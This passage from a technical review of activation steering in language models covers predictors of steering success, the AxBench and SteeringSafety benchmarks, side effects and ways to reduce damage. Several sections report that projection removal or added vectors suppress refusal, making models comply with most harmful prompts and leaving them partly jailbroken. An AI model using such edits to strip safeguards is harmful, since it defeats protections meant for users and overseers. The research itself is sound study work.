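Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the facts and vocabulary that a particular character needs. That is plausible, but every vector came from the same layer and from only ten contrasting prompts, each paired with 20 questions. A different layer or more varied prompts might have worked better for the characters.

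*Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods and found that they were also extremely brittle across models and tasks. DoLa compares the predictions of early and late layers, while function vectors and task vectors are computed from examples and inserted into a model to try to make it perform a task.

### What predicts success

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the activations used to build a vector that could predict, before steering, whether it is likely to work. They tested contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

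Two statistics predicted both larger effects and fewer inputs on which the edit moved behaviour the wrong way. One is *directional agreement*, the average cosine between each training pair's difference vector and the mean of those vectors. If the vectors point in scattered directions, their mean represents few of them well.

The other is how well the two classes separate along the difference of means:

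d' = (m₊ − m₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. With the averages of 8 and 4 from the worked example, d' is 4 if both standard deviations are 1, and 1 if both are 4. In the second case, many examples without the behaviour have higher projections than examples with it.

Changing the training prompts helped little. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a prewritten answer. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but steered about equally well on average.

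In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, and that more steerable behaviours needed fewer. The lengths of the individual differences varied by about the same proportion in easy and hard datasets, so the hard ones are distinguished by inconsistent direction, not inconsistent length. Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours, but tested only fixed vectors. The 2025 paper leaves open whether its findings extend to affine edits such as those of Marshall and colleagues or Singh and colleagues.

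In September 2026, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai) extended these results to newer models. This larger study used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its best predictor was a *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two classes. In one dimension this is half the square of d', but the ratio includes variance in every direction, not just along v.

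They compared it with directional agreement and two more elaborate measures. *Manifold capacity* reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two classes, and *intrinsic dimension* estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy. The table shows each measure's correlation with steerability:

| Measure | Range over six models | Allowing for dataset | Allowing for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
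| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other active features and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. A high ratio therefore probably indicates that the vector is close to the true concept direction.

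However, part of the correlation may come from vector length. These studies generally add the raw difference of means, and when training pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The same multiplier then makes a smaller edit. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the correlation remains. Length less easily explains why Braun and colleagues also found fewer inputs where the edit had the opposite of its intended effect, since a longer vector should strengthen an effect without changing its sign.

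Bas and Novak found no clear link between separation and success across 50 behaviours, with a correlation of −0.045. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.32 to 0.24, rules out a strong relationship between the quantities they measured. But they did not divide the distance between the class averages by the spread within each class, so their measure did not account for how much the classes overlapped. They also scored how strongly the steered replies showed a trait, not how much steering had changed it, so a model may score highly on a trait it already had.

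The evidence therefore supports checking agreement and signal-to-noise before using a vector, at least for addition on multiple-choice questions. These studies did not show that the same statistics predict success for removal, capping or rotation. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) points out that vectors that work in a few contexts tend to work in others, so a small trial is a sensible second check.

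### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

A statistic for a whole dataset can't show which inputs an edit will fail on. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, published in May 2026, suggests why those inputs may be hard to predict. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions.

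If a prompt has activation h, and h_c is an activation that would give a fluent reply expressing the concept, then the ideal edit for that prompt is h_c − h. The direction of this edit is the prompt's *axis*. The edit is a sum of contributions from many concepts, and their components at right angles to the axis must cancel out because the sum lies on the axis.

A steering vector averaged over many examples usually points somewhat away from the axis of any one prompt. Its component along the axis moves the activation towards the desired reply. Its perpendicular component can help or hinder, depending on whether the target concept or its competitors dominate it. This component can point in any direction around the axis, and only some ranges of direction are favourable.

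Suppose that a politeness vector also pushes towards formality. The same vector might work well on a business letter, where a polite reply is formal, but badly on a message to a friend, where a polite reply is warm and casual.

The paper proves that, within this framework, the favourable sectors can't be reliably identified from the axis and the steering vector alone. With more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, and the same sideways push can help or hinder, depending on the mixture. Average success can still be predictable, so the hypothesis is compatible with the statistics that worked for whole datasets.

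The main tests used 100 concepts from AxBench in two older models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, and every edit was an addition. In one test, the team shrank the sideways part of each vector. It then took higher strengths both to make the concept appear and to make the output break down, as the hypothesis predicts. But shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, which would have both effects under almost any theory. Restoring each vector's original length would have made the test more informative.

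The team also mapped the area around single prompts. They optimised vectors to produce a target reply, used these to define an axis and a plane across it, and measured how likely the reply became at points around the axis. The sectors where the reply was more or less likely stayed in roughly the same places along the axis. Sideways direction therefore matters, but this doesn't show that overlapping linear concepts are the cause, since moving across any smooth surface tends to give a better side and a worse side.

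The evidence that sectors are unpredictable is that prompts with similar axes showed no tendency to respond at similar strengths (r = −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but curved encoding or noisy judging could give the same result. In a further test, a formula based on the angle between vector and axis fitted best at one particular exponent, but the team chose the exponents to maximise the fit. Overlap between concepts is a reasonable explanation for uneven steering, and these experiments are consistent with it but do not rule out the alternatives.

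### AxBench

Most of the studies above compare vectors for one method, but *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods on the same tasks. It takes 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features and tests two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. GPT-4o mini helped generate 144 training examples for each concept, half of which express the concept.

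In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while a method is applied to bring the concept into the reply. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it responds to the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The team tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

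| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit to activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to make example replies likely | 0.026 |

(Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.)

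ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make replies containing it more likely. It steered almost as well as prompting in the 2B model but much worse in the 9B model, where prompting improved a lot. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but nearly the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept didn't improve steering either.

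All the vector methods in the table, including the learned direction, steered by addition. Their scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.543, so the method of finding the vector made about a twentyfold difference with the operator held fixed. The main results therefore show how much the choice of direction matters but provide almost no evidence about operators. Comparing a learned direction with addition to an SAE feature with clamping, for example, would mix the effects of direction and operator. The benchmark also tests only whether a method can add a concept, so it provides no evidence on removal or caps.

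In an extra experiment, Wu and colleagues compared operators on the same SAE features. Addition scored 0.165, clamping 0.088, and a floor 0.090. They tuned the strength for each concept in every case, so this looks like good evidence for addition.

The size of the gap is surprising, though, because clamping and addition should be identical on most tokens, where the feature is inactive. The printed formula may explain the gap, because it computes the feature's value as w·h, without the constant and threshold that normally set inactive features to zero. If the code does the same, clamping shifts the activations by a different amount at every token, even where the feature is inactive. That would also fit the paper's unexplained finding that very low clamp values affected the model much as high ones did.

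Wu and colleagues also tested whether directions learned in one model work in another. They fitted an affine map from one model's directions to the other's, then applied it to concepts they had not used to fit the map. Directions mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model scored 0.541, compared with 0.630 for directions trained in the 9B model. Directions mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model scored 0.444, compared with 0.509 for those trained in the 2B model. The mapped directions therefore keep most of the effect, but fitting the map requires trained directions for thousands of shared concepts in both models.

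Scores on the benchmark rose in 2026 with Jørgensen and Hansen's tuned clamps and with MetaSteer, but both changed several things besides the operator.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether one operator is better than another, an experiment has to keep five other things the same:

| Hold fixed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Direction | The same operator scored from 0.026 to 0.543 with different vectors on AxBench |
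| Layer | Difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.158 at layer 31 |
| Tokens | An edit to every token does far more than the same edit to one |
| Tuning effort | An operator that gets more attempts has more chances of a lucky result |
| Achieved effect | A weak edit usually does less damage than a strong one |

In experiments on the cylindrical hypothesis, the strength at which most outputs began to break down depended heavily on which tokens were edited. In Gemma 2B, it was 3 when the vector was added to all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens and 50 for the last prompt token alone. Comparing these options at the same nominal strength would therefore make editing only the last prompt token seem to have little effect, good or bad.

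Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings for each operator, choosing the best on the same examples and testing it on different ones. This is hard because addition has only a strength to tune, while a gate may also need a threshold and a layer for its detector. Giving each operator the same total number of trials is a reasonable compromise.

Operators can be compared at equal effect by tuning each one until the model refuses, say, 80% of harmful prompts, then comparing general ability and refusals of harmless prompts. Projection removal has no adjustable strength, so the other operators have to be tuned to match its effect. If an operator can't reach the target at any strength, that is also worth reporting.

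Operators should be compared on more than one direction, because some directions may suit one operator better than another. Repeating the comparison with, for example, a difference of means and a learned vector would show whether the ranking holds. The results should also include the share of inputs on which the edit moved behaviour the wrong way, because two operators could have the same average effect but differ greatly in this share.

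The angle and length study comes closest to this standard. The tool-call study also applied several operators to one direction, but it did not match their effects.

### Which operators have broad evidence

Different steering methods have mostly been a matter of different tests. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* observes that inventors tend to evaluate a method on their own datasets, where it does well, and often skip the datasets of earlier papers. The evidence is very uneven as a result:

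| Operator | Evidence from outside the inventing team |
|---|---|
| Addition | Many teams, models and behaviours, including well-documented failures |
| Projection removal | Several teams, mostly on refusal |
| Clamping SAE features | Several teams, with mixed results |
| Affine concept editing | A comparison by Siu and colleagues in three models |
| Caps and floors | Few teams, each with different tasks and directions |
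| Gated addition | A retest by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues in three models |
| Rotation | Several teams, usually with their own variants |
| Transport between distributions | A few retests, including Makarov's of the clustered version |
| Movement along fitted curves | Mainly the inventors' own experiments |

Independent tests have often produced less favourable results than the original ones, as with clustered transport, the on-off gate and angular steering. Addition has the longest list of known failures partly because many people have looked for them. A newer operator may have a short list only because nobody else has tested it yet.

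## Damage to other capabilities

An edit that controls its target behaviour can still make a model worse at other tasks. Stickland and co-authors found that steering sometimes lowered the quality of answers to complex questions about as much as halving the pretraining compute would have. Braun and colleagues cite this early result in their 2024 review of steering vectors.

### How an edit does damage

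**Overlap with other concepts.** An edit along v also shifts the projections on any directions that overlap with it. Suppose that u is the unit direction of an unrelated concept and v·u = 0.3. In the worked example, the projection on u then changes by 0.3 times the shift along v:

| Edit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Projection removal | +1.5 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
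| Clamping to 8 | +3.9 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Cap at 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

If another concept's direction overlaps with v, addition shifts that concept by the same amount in every activation, which is at least predictable. Removal and clamping raise it in some activations and lower it in others. Rotation towards v also shrinks the part of the activation perpendicular to v, so it weakens even concepts whose directions are at right angles to v.

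*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that training concentrates activations in a typical region, and that capability declines as addition pushes them out of it. If so, the riskiest edits are large additions and clamps at several times a feature's maximum. Removing a direction carries the same risk when projections onto it are usually far from zero, which probably explains the word fragments from the recurrent model. Caps and clamps within the normal range are safer, but even a normal projection may not fit the rest of the activation, as when a projection typical of refusals is combined with an activation from an algebra problem.

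Addition, clamping and removal usually edit nearly every token, although most tokens have little to do with the target behaviour. Caps and gates edit fewer if the threshold is right. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested a threshold-based edit, StTP, on Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept most of its capabilities with a compassion direction, but its MMLU score fell by 16 points with an honesty direction because neutral tokens lay on the wrong side of the threshold, so StTP edited them too.

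A small distortion from an edit can grow as it passes through the network, because later layers compute their outputs from the edited activation. Methods that edit many layers add a new distortion at each one. Errors also build up in the text, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. If an edit gives each token a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the reply off course, the chance of failure is 0.1% for a one-token answer, 6% for 64 tokens and 63% for 1,000 tokens. Any operator that stays on during generation has this problem. Editing only the prompt adds no new distortions during generation, but the edited prompt still influences the reply.

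### Overlap doesn't predict side effects well

If overlap explained most side effects, the cosine between two concept directions would predict them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers added one difference-of-means vector at a time, at strengths that did not make the text degenerate, and had a judge model score every reply on all 67 behaviours.

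Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and many other scores changed along with this.

Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. One reason is that cosine is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The cosine with the refusal direction also didn't indicate whether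 an edit would weaken refusal, so a low cosine isn't evidence that an edit is safe.

Raj found something similar with seven behaviours in four models. Cosine similarity was weakly related to the direction of a side effect (a rank correlation of 0.29) and unrelated to its size (0.04). Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the network, where they changed answer probability by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested. Unfortunately, steering often works best at the same depth. In the two Llama models and Mistral, 15 of the 21 layers Raj selected for their effect on the target behaviour were there.

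A better forecast has to account for what later layers do with the edit. Ong and colleagues used only unsteered text to learn a map from one layer's activations to a later layer's, then applied linear probes to the result. For the side effects the method flagged as major, it was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. These predictions can help researchers decide what to test, but they are not accurate enough to replace testing.

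### SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues first released their benchmark in 2025 and published an expanded version in 2026, which is the source of the results below. It measures how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others, using 18 datasets. The five methods differ in more than their operators:

| Method | Operator | Layers edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | Removal | All | All |
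| Affine concept editing | Removal to the "absent" average | One | All |
| Contrastive activation addition | Addition | One | Those after the user's instruction |
| PCA | Addition | One | All |
| LAT | Addition | Several | All |

PCA adds the main direction of variation in the activations themselves, while LAT uses the main direction of variation in differences between random pairs.

The team steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They then measured *entanglement*, the typical size of the change on datasets for other behaviours. It is the square root of the average squared change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. Here are the averages over the models and methods, in percentage points:

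| Behaviour affected | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Harmful changes outnumbered beneficial ones by 515 to 343. They were also larger, making up 84% of the sum of squared changes. The worst cases were far above the averages. One edit worsened a social behaviour by 76%, and steering against refusal reduced accuracy on moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another.

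Reasoning looks safe in these results, but the reasoning tests used multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single token, so errors could not build up. Filtering out settings that disturb the model's behavior on ordinary instructions also kept entanglement down. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

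In Llama, plain removal passed the filter and got the model to comply with 80% of harmful validation prompts. The PCA and LAT additions reached 52% and 58% without the filter, but only 7% and 1% with it. So removal could suppress refusal while disturbing ordinary instructions less than addition did, perhaps because addition pushes every prompt equally. In Gemma and Qwen, the additions stayed below 4% even without the filter, probably because their strengths were too low. If so, their small side effects there don't show that addition is safe.

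### What conditional edits change

Siu and colleagues also replaced the filter with a gate like that of conditional activation steering, which edits only the prompts that resemble the target. The results depended on the behaviour:

- **Refusal:** the gate kept the effectiveness of unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the filtered level.
- **Hallucination:** gated steering was usually the most effective version and added only a little entanglement.
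- **Bias:** the gate did worse, because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, and it opened too often.

Prompts that trigger the gate still get the full edit. In Llama, even gated steering against one kind of hallucination left the model partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

### Behaviour and damage on one frontier

A *frontier* gives the most control an operator can provide at each level of acceptable damage. Here are two invented operators. Each cell gives the gain in the target behaviour, then the accuracy lost elsewhere, in percentage points:

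| Coefficient | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 / 0.4 | 3 / 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 11 / 1.8 | 6 / 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 14 / 4.2 | 9 / 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 13 / 9.0 | 11 / 3.5 |

X can gain at most 6 if we accept a loss of up to 1 point, 11 if we accept up to 3 points, and 14 if we accept up to 5. A coefficient of 2.0 is never worth using with X, because 1.5 gives more control and does less damage.

For the same 11-point gain on the target, Y lowers accuracy by 3.5 points and X by only 1.8. At equal coefficients, Y lowers accuracy less than X (half as much at 1.0, for example), but it also has a weaker effect on the target. Comparing operators at equal effect avoids favoring one just because its effect is weaker.

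### How far can contrastive activation addition go?

Raj's study, published in November 2026, applied this idea to contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards and coordination with other AIs. For each one, Raj did the following:

1. Choose the layer where adding and subtracting the vector had the largest combined effect on the behaviour, ignoring damage.
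2. At that layer, test coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.
3. Keep those whose loss was within the limit on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). The whole 95% confidence interval had to be within the limit on each test.
4. Pick the remaining coefficient with the largest effect, fix it, and test it on new questions.

If no coefficient qualified, the procedure left the model unedited. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases for each limit:

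| Limit on accuracy loss | Cases with an edit | Edits that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

An edit passed if it kept its effect and stayed within the damage limit. With the limit at 1 point, 23 of the 24 edits kept their effect, so failures were almost always due to damage.

Limited samples may explain part of that failure. Suppose an edit changes 4% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends to a loss of about 1 percentage point. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may explain some failures at the strictest limit.

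Across the edits selected under all three limits, the probability of the intended answer on new questions rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The average gain was 16.8 points in Llama 2, 16.3 in Mistral, 8.8 in Llama 3.1 and 8.1 in Qwen. Larger gains did not mean safer edits. At the 1-point limit, none of Llama 2's three edits passed, while four of Mistral's five did. At the 3-point limit, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen the highest, 12 of 14.

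The behaviours also differed once the models wrote free text. A judge model rated replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour, using the edits selected under the 3-point limit:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, as one might expect if both edits made the model slightly worse at recalling facts.

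### What perplexity and multiple-choice tests miss

The edits selected under the 3-point limit had little measured effect on three multiple-choice tests. On GSM8K, where the model works through mathematics problems in writing, they lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points. The test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average loss was much larger than the 3-point limit.

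Llama 3.1 was also still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj subtracted the refusal vector, and on 5 of 24 when Raj added the hallucination vector. A multiple-choice test can't detect this failure because it ends after one answer.

Scoring can also hide problems. On its political questions, SteeringSafety compared the probabilities of the two options because 67% of the replies from steered versions of Llama named neither. This is a reasonable way to measure political leaning, but it records a preference even when the model fails to answer.

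Perplexity on ordinary text doesn't test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, because the model predicts each token after text that somebody else wrote. Perplexity also averages over all tokens. If an edit divides the probability of one token in every hundred by ten and leaves the others alone, perplexity rises by only 2.3%, even if that token is the digit that decides whether a calculation is right. In Raj's study, perplexity rose by 6.6% on average, too little to suggest a 10-point loss in mathematics.

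Some increase in perplexity may be desirable. Braun and colleagues point out that a model steered away from toxicity should be worse at predicting toxic text. They recommend measuring perplexity on high-quality text and also testing the model on small versions of popular benchmarks.

Fluency measures can also disagree. *VISPA* (2026), a system that steers models towards different human values, compared three ways of building its vectors. One produced the least gibberish and another the least repetition. Overall, steering raised perplexity by 15%, from 13.98 to 16.05, which the paper describes as minimal.

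### Twenty-three methods on the same concepts

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It measured how well each method added a concept to replies, and it combined eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

The methods were compared by plotting side effects against expression of the concept over each method's whole range of coefficients. Comparing them at equal coefficients would have been useless. In the 2B model, 5 was the highest coefficient tried for the difference of means and the lowest tried for ODESteer, which moves activations along a learned path.

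In both models, any activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects. This hardly depended on the weights given to the eleven measures. With random weights, prompting stayed on the Pareto frontier of concept strength and side effects more than 99% of the time. When a few measures received most of the weight, it stayed there 89% of the time in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model.

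The next table gives results for seven methods in the 9B model, each at the strength with the best overall score. A judge rated all three qualities from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR, learned vectors at every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
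| S-PSR, the same method at one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Spherical steering | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Spherical steering did little damage but also had almost no effect on the concept, so it doesn't count as a safe way to add a concept. The difference of means reduced relevance far more than A-PSR did and produced only a third of the gain in the concept. Both methods add vectors, but A-PSR learns its directions and adjusts the strength for each token, so the operator alone doesn't determine the damage.

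Damage can also grow when the input is in another language. With the difference of means in the 2B model, the gain in concept was 0.31 in English and averaged the same across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. However, the loss in relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A strength that looks acceptable in English may therefore be too high in another language, even if the target behaviour changes as expected.

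These results strongly support trying a prompt first when the aim is to add a concept. They are less informative about suppressing a behaviour, especially when users try to get around the prompt.

### Reducing the damage

Lowering the strength of the edit is the remedy with the most evidence. In Raj's study, the size of the edit relative to the activation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss in text prediction and 0.57 with the loss in mathematics. Yang and colleagues also found that side effects generally grew with strength. Some weak edits improved scores on other tasks, but these gains disappeared or became losses when the team reversed the direction. A weaker edit also gives less control, so the useful setting is the weakest one that achieves the required effect.

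In *One Token Can Be Enough*, editing only the start of a reply often kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less damage. This makes sense if errors build up while the edit stays on. Editing only the start is less suitable for a behaviour that may appear only late in a long reply.

The evidence is mixed on whether editing fewer layers reduces damage to other capabilities. Selecting layers protected mathematical ability in the rotation experiments, but A-PSR edits every layer and did better than its single-layer version on all three measures in the table. Several small edits may keep activations closer to their usual range than one large edit does. The damage probably depends on the total disturbance rather than the number of layers.

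Stickland and co-authors proposed training a model before steering it, so that its outputs on harmless prompts stay close to the unsteered model's when the vector is added. This targets the damage directly, but it changes the model's weights, and avoiding that is one of steering's attractions. The filter in SteeringSafety applies a similar test without training, by rejecting edits that change ordinary outputs too much. Entanglement rises without that filter, which suggests that closeness to the original outputs is a useful criterion, but this doesn't show how well training for it works.

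Chen and co-authors (2025) developed *persona vectors*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as differences of means for character traits. An automated procedure builds each vector from a written description of the trait. One can subtract the vector while the model runs to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced, or use it to monitor the trait.

Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, called *preventative training*, can also help prevent the trait. The vector already supplies the shift that would help the model fit the training data, so fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. After training, the model runs without the vector, which avoids disturbing every token during use. Fine-tuning with the vector present could still affect other abilities, so the finished model needs the same tests of knowledge, reasoning and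 long replies as a steered one.
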